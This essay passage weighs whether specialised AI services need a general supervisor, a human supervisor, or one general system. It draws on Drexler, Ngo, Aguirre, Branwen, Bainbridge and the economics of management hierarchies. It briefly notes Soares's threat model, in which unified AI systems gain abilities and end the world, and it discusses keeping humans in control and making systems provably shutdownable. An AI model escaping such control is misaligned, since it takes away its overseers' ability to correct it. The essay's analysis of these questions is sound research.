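This arrangement suits gaps that recur. After two or three recalls, a development service could use the records to build a recall service, automating the warehouse's old practice of writing procedures for events that had surprised it. The first recall is harder. If the recall letter comes at noon and the new service takes a day to train, the stock will have gone before the service is ready. Faster training would not fully solve the problem, because even a metalearning system needs some examples. Ngo's point about jobs with too little training data therefore applies to it as much as to any other narrow system.

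Drexler writes that developing a new service also requires understanding its purpose, with guidance from human requests, inferred preferences and experience in use. If the service has to handle a recall that nobody foresaw, that understanding includes most of what a general supervisor was supposed to contribute. Some of the breadth of understanding has therefore moved from the component that runs the services to the component that designs them.

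This weakens the claim that narrow coordinators are enough more than it weakens Drexler's position. He expects development services to produce both narrow and broad services, and he describes the components of advanced systems as differentiated but not necessarily narrow. His firm claim is that no component has to be a single autonomous agent with every ability. A broad planning service that drafts a plan and stops would be consistent with CAIS and would also count as a general-purpose supervisor.

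### Whether one service ends up general

Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), expects some component to become general whether or not its designers want it to. He argued this in a 2022 reply to an imaginary Drexler, warning that he might be paraphrasing Drexler's views unfairly. He wrote that engineers who split AI into separate services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which leaves the services too weak to matter, or put so much general intelligence into one service that the whole alignment problem reappears there.

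Soares does not explain what the heart of intelligence is, and says he is summarising his views without fully arguing for them. Ngo's essay-writing example offers one possible argument, that some understanding works only when it is all in one place. The other half of the dilemma fits the development service above, where the breadth moved from one component to another. But Soares is mainly concerned with danger. He thinks systems without such divisions would rapidly gain abilities and end the world before people with divided services could prevent it. A warehouse firm could reject that forecast and still accept his dilemma.

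Readers of the 2019 report raised a more practical objection to Drexler's claim that a general agent is harder to build than a set of services. His reason is that a general agent must fit all its functions inside one autonomous system. The readers replied that if excellent planning services are available, someone could connect a plan maker to a plan executor, give the pair internet access so that it can call on other services, and have something very like a general agent. They added that it is not obvious why this would be hard.

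One answer is that the pair would still consist of two bounded services. The plan maker works for an hour and returns a plan, and the executor carries out the next step and stops. Neither is trained to pursue a goal over years, and people can read the plan before anyone acts on it. That may matter a good deal for safety, but a time limit does not make a system narrow. The breadth of the pair depends almost entirely on the breadth of the plan maker. If the plan maker can spend its hour on any task, it is Ngo's general overseer with a time limit. If it can plan only for warehouses, it is narrow, and connecting it to an executor produces a warehouse manager.

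### Drexler after large language models

Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2 and does not discuss foundation models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says the timing excuses this omission and credits him with expecting millions of AIs when others expected one huge unified system.

Drexler originally imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but by 2023 single language models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that packing broad abilities into one system would be too complex. He also expected the most versatile services to be those that interpret what people want and coordinate other models. That would make the coordinator the broadest component in the system, which is close to Ngo's position.

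Since then Drexler has tried to fit general models into the older scheme in his online essay series, *AI Prospects*. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised domains, each with a core of its own. In an economy of such models, he argues, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A firm could use one model for the core knowledge and have it call on specialists for the rest. This describes current orchestrators well. But "specialized" here refers to the model's job, and a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even if it only coordinates.

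*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of 27 of Drexler's articles, divides the supervisor's work among several parties. Competing AI models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed authority and resources, while monitoring reveals problems so that the plans can change. Drexler models this arrangement on large institutions, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything about the spacecraft and no unified agent controls the project. He expects smarter systems to do better in each of these roles and does not ask for weak components. His way around Soares's dilemma is to let a service be extremely capable as long as its task is bounded.

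He takes the spread of systems with many components, and of orchestration in particular, as a sign that AI is moving in the direction he described. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ngo's view also predicts such systems, provided that a general model directs them. The two views can be told apart by how much the directing component can do. In Magentic-One and similar systems, that component is a general language model.

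That leaves Ngo's question of whether an overseer made of bounded services could compete with a unified one. In Drexler's scheme, one model has to write out a plan fully enough for a second to criticise it and for a person to choose it, and anything the first model considered but left out is lost. But dividing the overseer also lets the firm run several planners at once, use a cheap specialist wherever one exists and replace a bad component without changing the others.

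Some critics of the 2019 report expect unified systems to take over from structured ones task by task. They think a unified system will do better on the tasks it was trained for if it has enough data, computing power and model capacity, and a structured one will do better when these are scarce. At any given time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks, while unified systems gradually took over the older ones. In the warehouse, a unified system would take over blocked aisles first, and product recalls would stay with a structured system longest because they supply far less data. Ngo draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of data, because he expects a general system to bring skills learned elsewhere. Both predictions can hold if a general model does the planning within the structured system, but then the coordinator is no longer narrow.

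## The cases for a human supervisor and for a single general system

Even if the supervisor needs broad understanding, a firm doesn't have to put a general-purpose AI in charge of specialised ones. It can leave a person in charge, since people already have the breadth needed to handle a product recall. Or it can drop the layers and let one general system do all the work.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

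Drexler expects people to give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a short delay can mean losing. Machines respond faster than people, so competition will push people to let AI act directly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, and people may not agree on what counts as a good result. A person can use the AI's abilities without handing over these decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

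A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a warehouse manager could decide in March that any supplier's letter containing the word "overheat" will stop all picks of the item it names. If such a letter arrives in June, software can act on it within a second. Drexler thinks events will rarely require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed, and that even then a person could quickly choose from a list of good options.

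He does not want the AI to rank the options by a single score, because it can't be sure how people weigh costs against risks. It should instead use a Pareto criterion, which discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose the supplier's desk lamp may have the same fault as the night light, and the system estimates the following:

| Option | Cost | Chance of a house fire |
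|---|---|---|
| Recall every lamp | $90,000 | 0.1% |
| Recall the lamps region by region | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Halt sales until a test comes back | $15,000 | 1% |
| Do nothing | $0 | 4% |

The system can drop the regional recall, because a full recall is cheaper and safer. The choice among the other three depends on how much the firm will pay to avoid a fire. The manager can decide how much without being a better forecaster than the AI.

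She still depends on the AI for the numbers and the list. If the true chance of a fire after halting sales is 10%, the table will mislead her. Drexler would avoid training advisers to get particular proposals accepted, but he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons.

Drexler points out that the law requires human oversight in some fields, such as biomedical research on living subjects, so oversight is part of the task and not an obstacle to it. AI could describe each research proposal's likely consequences for people and predict which proposals would worry them, so that reviewers spend their limited time on those. More generally, he expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless they are forced out, because the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions.

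### Tools without an autonomous general system

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay on AI policy, wants governments to settle this rather than leave it to the preferences of senior people. They would prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman competence, and encourage "Tool AI" instead. Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties would face ordinary liability. Hard limits on computing power would serve as a backstop.

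Aguirre's proposal would allow an autonomous scheduler in the upper role, running the warehouse floor all night, even if it is very good at its job, because it isn't general. It would also allow a highly capable general model that only answers the manager's questions, because that model lacks autonomy. Both would be subject to regulation. The proposal would exclude a superhuman general orchestrator that runs the warehouse on its own. The supervising layer could therefore still use a general AI's knowledge, as long as people make the important decisions.

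He also favours composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. Such a system could be highly general and highly capable even if no component came close to being both. When a component acts by itself, he wants a guarantee consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but extending such proofs to AI systems is still only a goal.

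Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a single setting may control whether an orchestrator runs each request at once or shows it to a manager first. A firm that wants to save the manager's time can change that setting in a minute, unless the law or its own caution prevents it.

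### Whether advice can compete with action

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push firms to change that setting. He relies partly on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed.

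Amdahl's law is a much weaker argument against human supervision when the process is slow. Suppose that in the recall an AI drafts a plan in 4 minutes, the manager approves it in 1 minute, and the robots need 180 minutes to move the stock. Removing the manager would save 1 minute out of 185, or about 0.5%. But if the routing program resolves a conflict between two robots in 0.05 seconds and a person takes 5 seconds to approve each solution, the approval takes up 99% of the time. Amdahl's law therefore supports Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. The boundary between them will probably move as machines get faster. If planning and moving the stock became ten times as fast, the manager's minute would take up about 5% of the total.

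Branwen also expects the quality of human choices to fall behind. His example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still improved their results by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

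Drexler wants strategic decision makers to choose among an AI's suggestions, as players do in advanced chess. The example is awkward for him because it is good evidence that people will stop adding skill to an AI's decisions. It is much weaker evidence that they will stop adding preferences, because chess players agree that the aim is to win, and a program can pursue that aim without asking anyone. There is no such agreement about how many dollars the warehouse should spend on reducing the risk of a fire.

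Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data and test its own ideas learns more than one that studies a fixed set of records. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Experts' records also have gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A system trained only on those records may fail badly outside routine use, which is a serious problem for a supervisor that has to handle exceptions.

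This argument mostly concerns training, however. A firm could train a system by having it act in a simulator and then use it only as an adviser, as a chess program that learned by playing can list good moves. The harder problem is that simulators cover few of the unusual events that a supervisor faces.

Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of systems that act, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. His case also concerns whether systems act on their own, not how general they are. If he is right, firms will remove people from the loop, but they may replace them with narrow coordinators.

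In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo applies similar reasoning to a chief executive. Once she can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the firm has no reason to keep her. He expects the narrow AIs to merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

A reader of the essay replied that keeping a person in charge need not slow a firm drastically. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, and the person would only check that the plan made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services. Ngo answered that the AI would then be doing the chief executive's job while the human stood ready to stop it, much as a board of directors does now. The reader was less worried by this, since people have significant control over today's chief executives.

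If Ngo's comparison with a board is right, the human position and the general-AI position are compatible, because a person supervises a general AI, which supervises the specialised systems. Human control then depends on how well the person can check the general AI's work.

### People left to watch a machine

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, gives reasons to expect that people will be bad at checking automatic systems. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

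Human supervisors struggle to monitor a system in which little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when events were rare. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

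Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again after years of monitoring, and handling a failure usually takes more skill than normal operation. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

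Bainbridge's deepest objection applies even to a competent, attentive operator. A firm installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working properly. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her definition of an irony, a solution that makes a problem bigger, to the field that studies people at work with machines.

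She does suggest remedies. Operators can run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers can make the computer work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Failures should also be obvious, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop by itself. Automatic stopping suits a warehouse better than an aircraft, because a warehouse can pause while the manager reads the supplier's letter.

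All of these remedies require investment, and Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators intervene so rarely. Her argument is weaker against a supervisor who regularly chooses between options than against one who waits for failures, because making those choices keeps the supervisor informed and in practice.

People can still be good checkers when they are paying attention. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether language models could spot sales-style forecasts that had been deliberately spoiled, for example by adding a false trend or compressing the curve. The models caught unrealistic trends reliably, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. They struggled with stretched or compressed forecasts, which human experts found easy. The human evaluator beat every model in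 every category.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, although the newer models in the test were not reliably better than the older ones. The experiment also tested a person who was looking for errors in a set that contained many, whereas Bainbridge's operator might watch a forecaster for months before its first bad forecast.

### One system for many tasks

The case for dropping the layers begins with Ngo's observation in *Comments on CAIS* that humans use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system would probably be more efficient than rebuilding those faculties for each one. A system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would also avoid retraining. Ngo thinks such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

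Merging specialised services into one system saves more parameters when their tasks have more in common. Suppose ten services each need 9 billion parameters for shared abilities, such as reading and planning, and 1 billion for their own task. As separate systems, they need 10 × (9 + 1) = 100 billion parameters. A single system that holds the shared part once needs 9 + (10 × 1) = 19 billion. If each service instead needs 1 billion shared parameters and 9 billion of its own, the single system needs 1 + (10 × 9) = 91 billion, and merging saves only 9%.

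Reading a recall notice, writing to customers and correcting a stock record probably require many of the same skills. Ngo's analogy with people gives less reason to expect those skills to carry over to routing 300 robots at once or predicting how a protein folds, because people can't do either unaided. Systems that do these more specialised tasks are also the ones a supervisor is most likely to direct.

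By contrast, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize, predicts that 1,000 different narrow networks will beat one general system at any real business or military objective, given the same data and computing power. Its reason is that the general system takes longer to train, test and run. The essay offers this as a wager and doesn't test it.

Training costs could still favour the general system. At Barnett's made-up prices, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with the general model, which is cheaper from the second task onwards.

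This result depends heavily on the cost of automating a task from scratch. If that cost is c billion dollars, the approaches break even at 999 / (c − 1) tasks. At $10 billion a task, the general model breaks even only after 111 tasks. Some specialised systems cost far less than general ones. Aguirre reports that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, a general language model from 2023. A firm that can rent an existing general model doesn't have to pay for its training, so it would compare only the cost of adapting the model with the cost of a new specialised system.

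Barnett's figures are also compatible with layered automation. They support a common origin for many systems, but the adapted versions can still run separately, each doing one job under a supervisor. Barnett expects separate, compressed versions because they are cheaper to run.

### Comparisons in weather and medicine

Specialised systems have a strong advantage in weather forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds that no agent built on a language model matches the specialised AI weather models at numerical prediction. One of those models, FourCastNet, matches a leading conventional forecasting system in short-range forecasts of large-scale variables, and papers on later models report broader gains.

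Giving a general model better access to weather data helps with some tasks. *Zephyrus* (2025) connected five language models to weather data and tools and compared them with a version that received only text. With the tools, GPT-5.2 identified locations with 90.4% accuracy. Every model failed completely at forecasting the global climate three months ahead and struggled to write weather reports.

Language models tend to invent numbers when they write about the weather by themselves, and a layered arrangement can partly solve this problem. In *AFDBench* (2026), a specialised Google model called WeatherNext 2 supplies the forecast, and a language model with 7 billion parameters turns it into a discussion like those US forecasters publish. The language model was trained with rewards for accurate temperatures and correct format. In tests on 1,033 discussions from two forecast offices that it had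 not seen in training, its score for faithfulness to the source data rose from 0.881 to 0.940, and its score for professional style from 0.318 to 0.619. The language model interprets the forecast but does not improve it. The survey warns against confusing interpretation with improvement, and recommends holding the numerical forecast fixed when measuring whether language-based coordination helps with warnings and responses.

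General models outperform specialised ones more often in medicine. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases, and the general-purpose ones consistently beat those specialised in medicine. However, the medical models performed better for their size, which matters to a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers.

Large general models may score higher in such comparisons simply because they are larger. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) reduces this problem by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, using questions about biomedical research articles. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B and the medical model based on it, II-Medical-8B, differed significantly, and in several cases the general model scored higher. The extra medical training had little detectable benefit on this test.

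However, a specialised clinical tool, OpenEvidence, ranked first in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which experts judged answers to questions that had come up during patient care. The study compared finished products, so specialised training is only one possible reason for the result. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper reporting that general models beat clinical tools on benchmarks and another arguing that limited benchmarks can't support such a conclusion. The general models' lead in medicine is therefore less certain than the specialised models' lead in weather.

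The two fields probably differ because "specialised" means something different in each. A medical language model works with text, like the general model it came from, and shares most of that model's abilities. A weather model takes in large grids of measurements and outputs more grids, and the general model's skill with language is only a small part of that job.

### Where specialised systems are likely to remain

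Much of a firm's numerical forecasting, like weather forecasting, relies on a large amount of recurring data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) distinguishes such forecasts from those that rest on a few facts and rules of thumb. Conventional machine learning does best on recurring data, as long as the pattern holds. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025), a review, concludes that using language models to forecast such data takes a lot of computation without meaningfully improving accuracy. It recommends them as a complement, because they can connect a news report with its likely effect on the numbers. A warehouse could therefore keep its narrow sales forecaster and use a general model to identify a recall as the reason night lights stopped selling.

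Whether a specialist is worth building also depends on how many decisions it will make. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per decision, a compressed specialist costs a hundredth of a cent, and making the specialist costs $50,000. The specialist saves $0.0099 per decision, so it pays for itself after about 5 million decisions. A routing program that makes two million decisions a day reaches that number in three days. A system that sorts 5,000 customer complaints a day takes almost three years. A system that reads thirty recall notices a year would never recover the $50,000.

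If the general model became ten times cheaper to run, the routing specialist would still pay for itself in about a month, but the complaint sorter would take 30 years. Cheaper general models should therefore take over the low-volume language tasks first. Routing would stay specialised for longer, partly because it must also respond within a fraction of a second.

Driving is harder to classify. It produces plenty of recurring data and demands fast responses. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can already drive with fair reliability, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. He describes a compromise for such tasks, in which developers use half of their computing power for general training and half for a narrow range of skills. A driving system trained this way would be specialised but have broad knowledge, so it might need a general supervisor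 less often.

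## What the economics of hierarchies implies

One supervisor can serve more specialised systems when each needs help less often. Economists have worked out this relationship for human managers. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) considers a firm that cannot easily match each problem with somebody who knows the answer. Production workers therefore try every problem first and learn to solve the common ones, while specialised problem solvers deal with the rare or hard ones. Economists call this management by exception, and it has the same structure as escalation in the warehouse.

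### How many workers one manager can serve

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *The Knowledge Economy at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*, give a simple version with two layers. Each worker takes on one problem per period and solves a share F of them. When she fails, she asks the manager, who spends a fraction h of the period on the question. The questions from n workers therefore take up nh(1 − F) of the manager's time. Setting this equal to one gives the span of control, the number of workers who keep one manager fully occupied:

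n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If a question takes a tenth of a period (h = 0.1), a manager can serve 20 workers who solve half of their problems, or 100 workers who solve 90% of them. Easier communication also lets a manager serve more workers. On the Erie railroad in the nineteenth century, managers could find a train's location from hourly telegraph reports without asking anyone. Unlike a good manager, a supervising model can be copied, so a small span of control makes its supervision expensive but not scarce.

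A manager who answers questions isn't producing anything herself, so her answers have to add more output than she would have produced alone. Suppose that workers can solve 30% of problems and the manager 70%. If a question takes half a period, she can serve 2.86 workers on average, and the team solves 0.7 × 2.86 = 2.0 problems per period. The same people working separately would solve 0.3 × 2.86 + 0.7 = 1.56. If a question takes 90% of a period, she can serve only 1.59 workers, and the team solves 1.11 problems, compared with 1.18 if they worked separately. The team solves more only if a question takes less than about 82% of a period.

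A manager who knew only what her workers know could not answer any of their questions, so the team would never be worth forming. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about machines. No firm in its model uses the same AI in both layers. Developers who use one language model as both orchestrator and worker must have other reasons. For instance, several copies can work in parallel, and each then has a shorter record to process. These reasons don't require the orchestrator to be more general than its workers.

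How much a lower layer knows also depends on how easily it can get help. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, the fuller version of the model, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) find that low-skill workers learn less in a hierarchy than they would by themselves. Similarly, a warehouse firm might stop improving its routing program once a general model can handle the blocked aisles. Having a general supervisor would then create some of the need for one.

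There is some evidence that layers make human organisations more productive. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted the model to data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers, and estimated that hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30%. The estimate depends on the model being roughly right. Because the lawyers in both layers have similar training, it is also better evidence for having a supervisor than for having one with broad abilities.

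### Failures that nobody reports

In Garicano's model a worker always knows when she is stuck. Some automated systems do too, such as the routing program that reports a blocked shelf. But the sales forecaster gives no warning when a recall distorts its predictions. Somebody has to check its output. If checking one worker's output takes a fraction k of the manager's period, the span becomes

n = 1 / (k + h(1 − F))

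With k = 0.02, h = 0.1 and F = 0.9, the manager can serve 33 workers instead of 100. Even if the workers never failed, she could serve only 50, because she would still have to check their work. Improving the lower layer therefore helps less once checking takes up most of the manager's time.

Prices can show when a general system is worth using as a checker. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 tasks. A specialised system costs $0.01 per task and solves 90% of them, while a general system costs $0.50 per task and solves all of them. The general system can also check an output for $0.10. A narrow checker costs $0.001 per output, catches 80 of the specialised system's 100 failures and raises no false alarms.

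| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general system does every task | 1,000 × $0.50 | $500 | 0 |
| The specialist reports its own failures and the general system redoes them | $10 + 100 × $0.50 | $60 | 0 |
| The general system checks every output and redoes the failures | $10 + $100 + 100 × $0.50 | $160 | 0 |
| The narrow checker checks every output and the general system redoes the failures it catches | $10 + $1 + 80 × $0.50 | $51 | 20 |

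Layers are clearly worthwhile at these prices, since even the most expensive layered arrangement costs about a third as much as using the general system for everything. The choice of checker is less clear. General checking costs $109 more than narrow checking and catches 20 more failures, so it pays only if an undetected failure costs more than $5.45. A pair of socks sent to the wrong packing station probably costs less than that, but a recalled night light that reaches a customer costs far more. The firm might reasonably use a narrow checker for routing and a general checker for recalls.

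The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the narrow checker also flagged 100 good outputs and the general system redid those tasks, narrow checking would cost $101 and the threshold would fall to $2.95. If all the general system's prices fell tenfold, general checking would cost $25 and narrow checking $15, so general checking would be worthwhile once a failure cost more than $0.50. These figures are running costs. A firm that builds its own general model would also have training costs like those in Barnett's example.

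A firm with a narrow checker also still needs something that can redo the failed tasks. In the cheapest arrangement, the general system still handles 80 exceptions. Paying a person $5 for each one instead would bring the total cost to $411. If the firm could abandon a failed task at a loss of less than $0.50, it would need neither the person nor the general system. The example therefore supports narrow monitoring more strongly than narrow handling of exceptions.

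Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply similar reasoning to the choice between people and machines. In their model, an AI takes over a role when its cost, including the cost of the risks it brings, falls below a person's. They expect this to produce flatter hierarchies in which middle managers are especially exposed. The result depends on the assumption, which they don't claim always holds, that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than the cost of people does.

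### Knowing more and knowing different things

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that "knowledge is cumulative", meaning that someone who can solve harder problems can also solve all the easier ones. The manager therefore knows everything the workers know and more. This matters for general supervisors because the model has only one scale of knowledge, so it cannot represent a manager whose knowledge is broader than the workers' but who is worse at their jobs. The warehouse manager, for example, can deal with the recall notice but could not plan paths for 300 robots even if she had nothing else to do.

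Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model and keep the single scale. People differ in how much they know, while every copy of the AI knows the same amount, and a firm can run as many copies as its computing power allows. The person or AI that knows more takes the upper role. If the AI knows about as much as a former worker, it does routine work and the most knowledgeable people handle its exceptions. If it knows about as much as a former manager, it answers questions from the least knowledgeable people and still does routine work for those who know more than it does. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is lower if law or technology restricts the AI to giving advice, which limits it to the upper role.

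The model includes only one kind of AI, because Ide and Talamàs expect competition to direct computing power to the best system available. They cite a comparison in which ChatGPT outperformed BloombergGPT, a language model trained on financial data, on various financial tasks. That reasoning is more convincing for language than for numerical tasks, given the specialised models' lead in weather forecasting. Because the model has only one kind of AI, it cannot represent a general AI directing a specialised one, so it provides little evidence about that arrangement.

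*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) replaces the single scale of their earlier paper with two kinds of difficulty. Each problem has both, and an agent solves it only if the agent is good enough at both. The AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other. It tries every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. The paper also assumes that a referred problem takes as long as a new one, which removes the time saving that justified the hierarchy in Garicano's model.

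Layers can still pay, because the AI changes which problems reach the person. Two invented sets of 100 problems show how:

| | Different strengths | Person knows everything the AI knows |
|---|---|---|
| Both can solve | 40 | 40 |
| Only the person can solve | 20 | 20 |
| Only the AI can solve | 30 | 0 |
| Neither can solve | 10 | 40 |
| Person's success rate on all problems | 60% | 60% |
| Person's success rate on the AI's failures | 20 of 30, or 67% | 20 of 60, or 33% |

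In the first case the AI removes 30 problems the person would have wasted her time on, but in the second it removes only problems she could have solved. A hierarchy that saves no time is worthwhile only if the upper layer succeeds more often on the lower layer's failures than it would on fresh problems.

Ide and Talamàs note that the same model could describe two types of AI. The upper AI could be another specialist, no better overall than the lower one, provided it is strong where the lower one fails. For example, a warehouse could pass packages with unreadable labels to a system that only recognises products from photographs. This works for known kinds of failure, but a product recall may fall outside the strengths of both specialists.

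The person and the AI may be able to solve some problems together that neither can solve alone. Suppose that this is true of 6 of the last 10 problems in the first case. The person then succeeds on 26 of the 30 referrals, or 87%. Ngo doubts that separate services can combine their knowledge in this way. Of the problems that neither agent can solve alone, the organisation in the paper can solve a share that Ide and Talamàs set in advance rather than derive from how broad either agent is. The model therefore shows what combining knowledge is worth, but not what kind of supervisor can do it.

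The share does affect what happens when the lower layer becomes more general. Suppose the AI improves at its weaker skill and can now solve 3 of the 20 problems that only the person could solve and 5 of the 10 that neither could. Without any combining, the person now succeeds on 17 of 22 referrals, or 77%, up from 67%. She receives fewer problems and spends less time on ones she cannot solve. If those 5 were among the 6 that the two could already solve together, her success rate instead falls from 87% to 82%. A more general lower layer can therefore make a supervisor's time either more or less valuable.

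### Breadth at the top

Other economists do place the broadest knowledge at the top. A 2012 paper by Ferreira and Sah covers generalist and specialist managers, and a more recent model derives a hierarchy from the links between fields. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) uses the example of a port. A customs specialist understands inspections and a terminal operator understands loading, but a customs delay also affects which berths are free and when trains can leave. Someone has to work out how these activities fit together before the specialists can work separately.

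Bonomi measures this linking work by taking two pieces of required knowledge at random and finding the probability that they come from different fields. If a share pᵢ of the knowledge comes from field i, the probability is

d = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Each unit of ordinary work needs no linking work if it falls in one field, 0.5 units if it is split equally between two fields, and 0.75 units if it is split equally among four. In a port with four equal fields, one coordinator can do all 0.75 units and leave four purely specialist jobs. Alternatively, a top coordinator can divide the port into two pairs of fields, which takes 0.25 units, and two middle coordinators can do 0.25 units each. The top coordinator then does a third as much work as the single coordinator but still has to understand all four fields. Bonomi proves that in any organisation that minimises labour in this model, responsibilities get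 progressively narrower from top to bottom.

The top role is broad because of the assumption that people need knowledge of several fields to resolve the links between them. Drexler's limited-overlap argument could still apply, since the port's coordinator may need to know far less about each field than the specialists do. Like Drexler's translation system, the coordinator also has wide knowledge but only one job.

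The rest of the organisation is narrow because each worker has a fixed stock of knowledge to spread across fields, so learning about trains means knowing less about customs. This assumption is reasonable for people but weaker for language models. If a model can cover more fields with little loss of depth, the firm needs another reason to use specialists, such as their lower running costs.

In Bonomi's model, AI can do either the specialist work or the coordination, and firms use their limited AI capacity where it has the greatest advantage over people. If AI takes over specialist work, people move into coordination, and if it takes over coordination, they move into narrower jobs. Bonomi's main concern is that citizens who do narrow jobs may be worse at judging complicated policies, so the most profitable use of AI could harm democracy. The model does not determine which use is more profitable.

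Crémer, Garicano and Prat studied a different reason for a coordinator in *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007). Each part of a firm benefits from a specialised language that describes its common events precisely. Two parts can adopt a shared language that suits neither of them perfectly, or keep their own and use a translator. If ten departments each kept their own language, they would form 45 pairs, and the firm would need 45 translators who each know two languages, or one who knows all ten.

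A translator of this kind has to know what the departments' words mean but doesn't need to be able to do their work. An automated one might be quite narrow. Machine-readable tool descriptions already give many systems a shared format, and a conventional program can convert a list of shelves into the form the routing program accepts. The supplier's letter is harder to translate because nobody agreed on its vocabulary in advance. A supervisor needs a broader knowledge of language when more of its messages come from outside the organisation.

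### When human attention is the limit

A person may also stay at the top because some decisions have to wait for her. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager whose subordinates each take up a fraction c of her time. AI reduces the routine part of that fraction, but a floor f remains for decisions that still need a person:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the time each subordinate takes without AI, K is the firm's stock of AI that helps with coordination, and γ is how effectively that AI saves time. If c₀ = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the manager can serve 10 subordinates without AI. When γK reaches 9, c falls to 0.028 and she can serve about 36. However much AI the firm adds, she can never serve more than 1/0.02 = 50. Without the floor f, she could serve 100 at γK = 9, and that number would keep growing as the firm added AI.

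The floor also limits how far the number of layers can fall. Farach estimates the number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the number of workers by the logarithm of the span and rounding up. A firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers with a span of 10 and three with a span of 50. Without the floor, a span of 1,000 would reduce the number to two.

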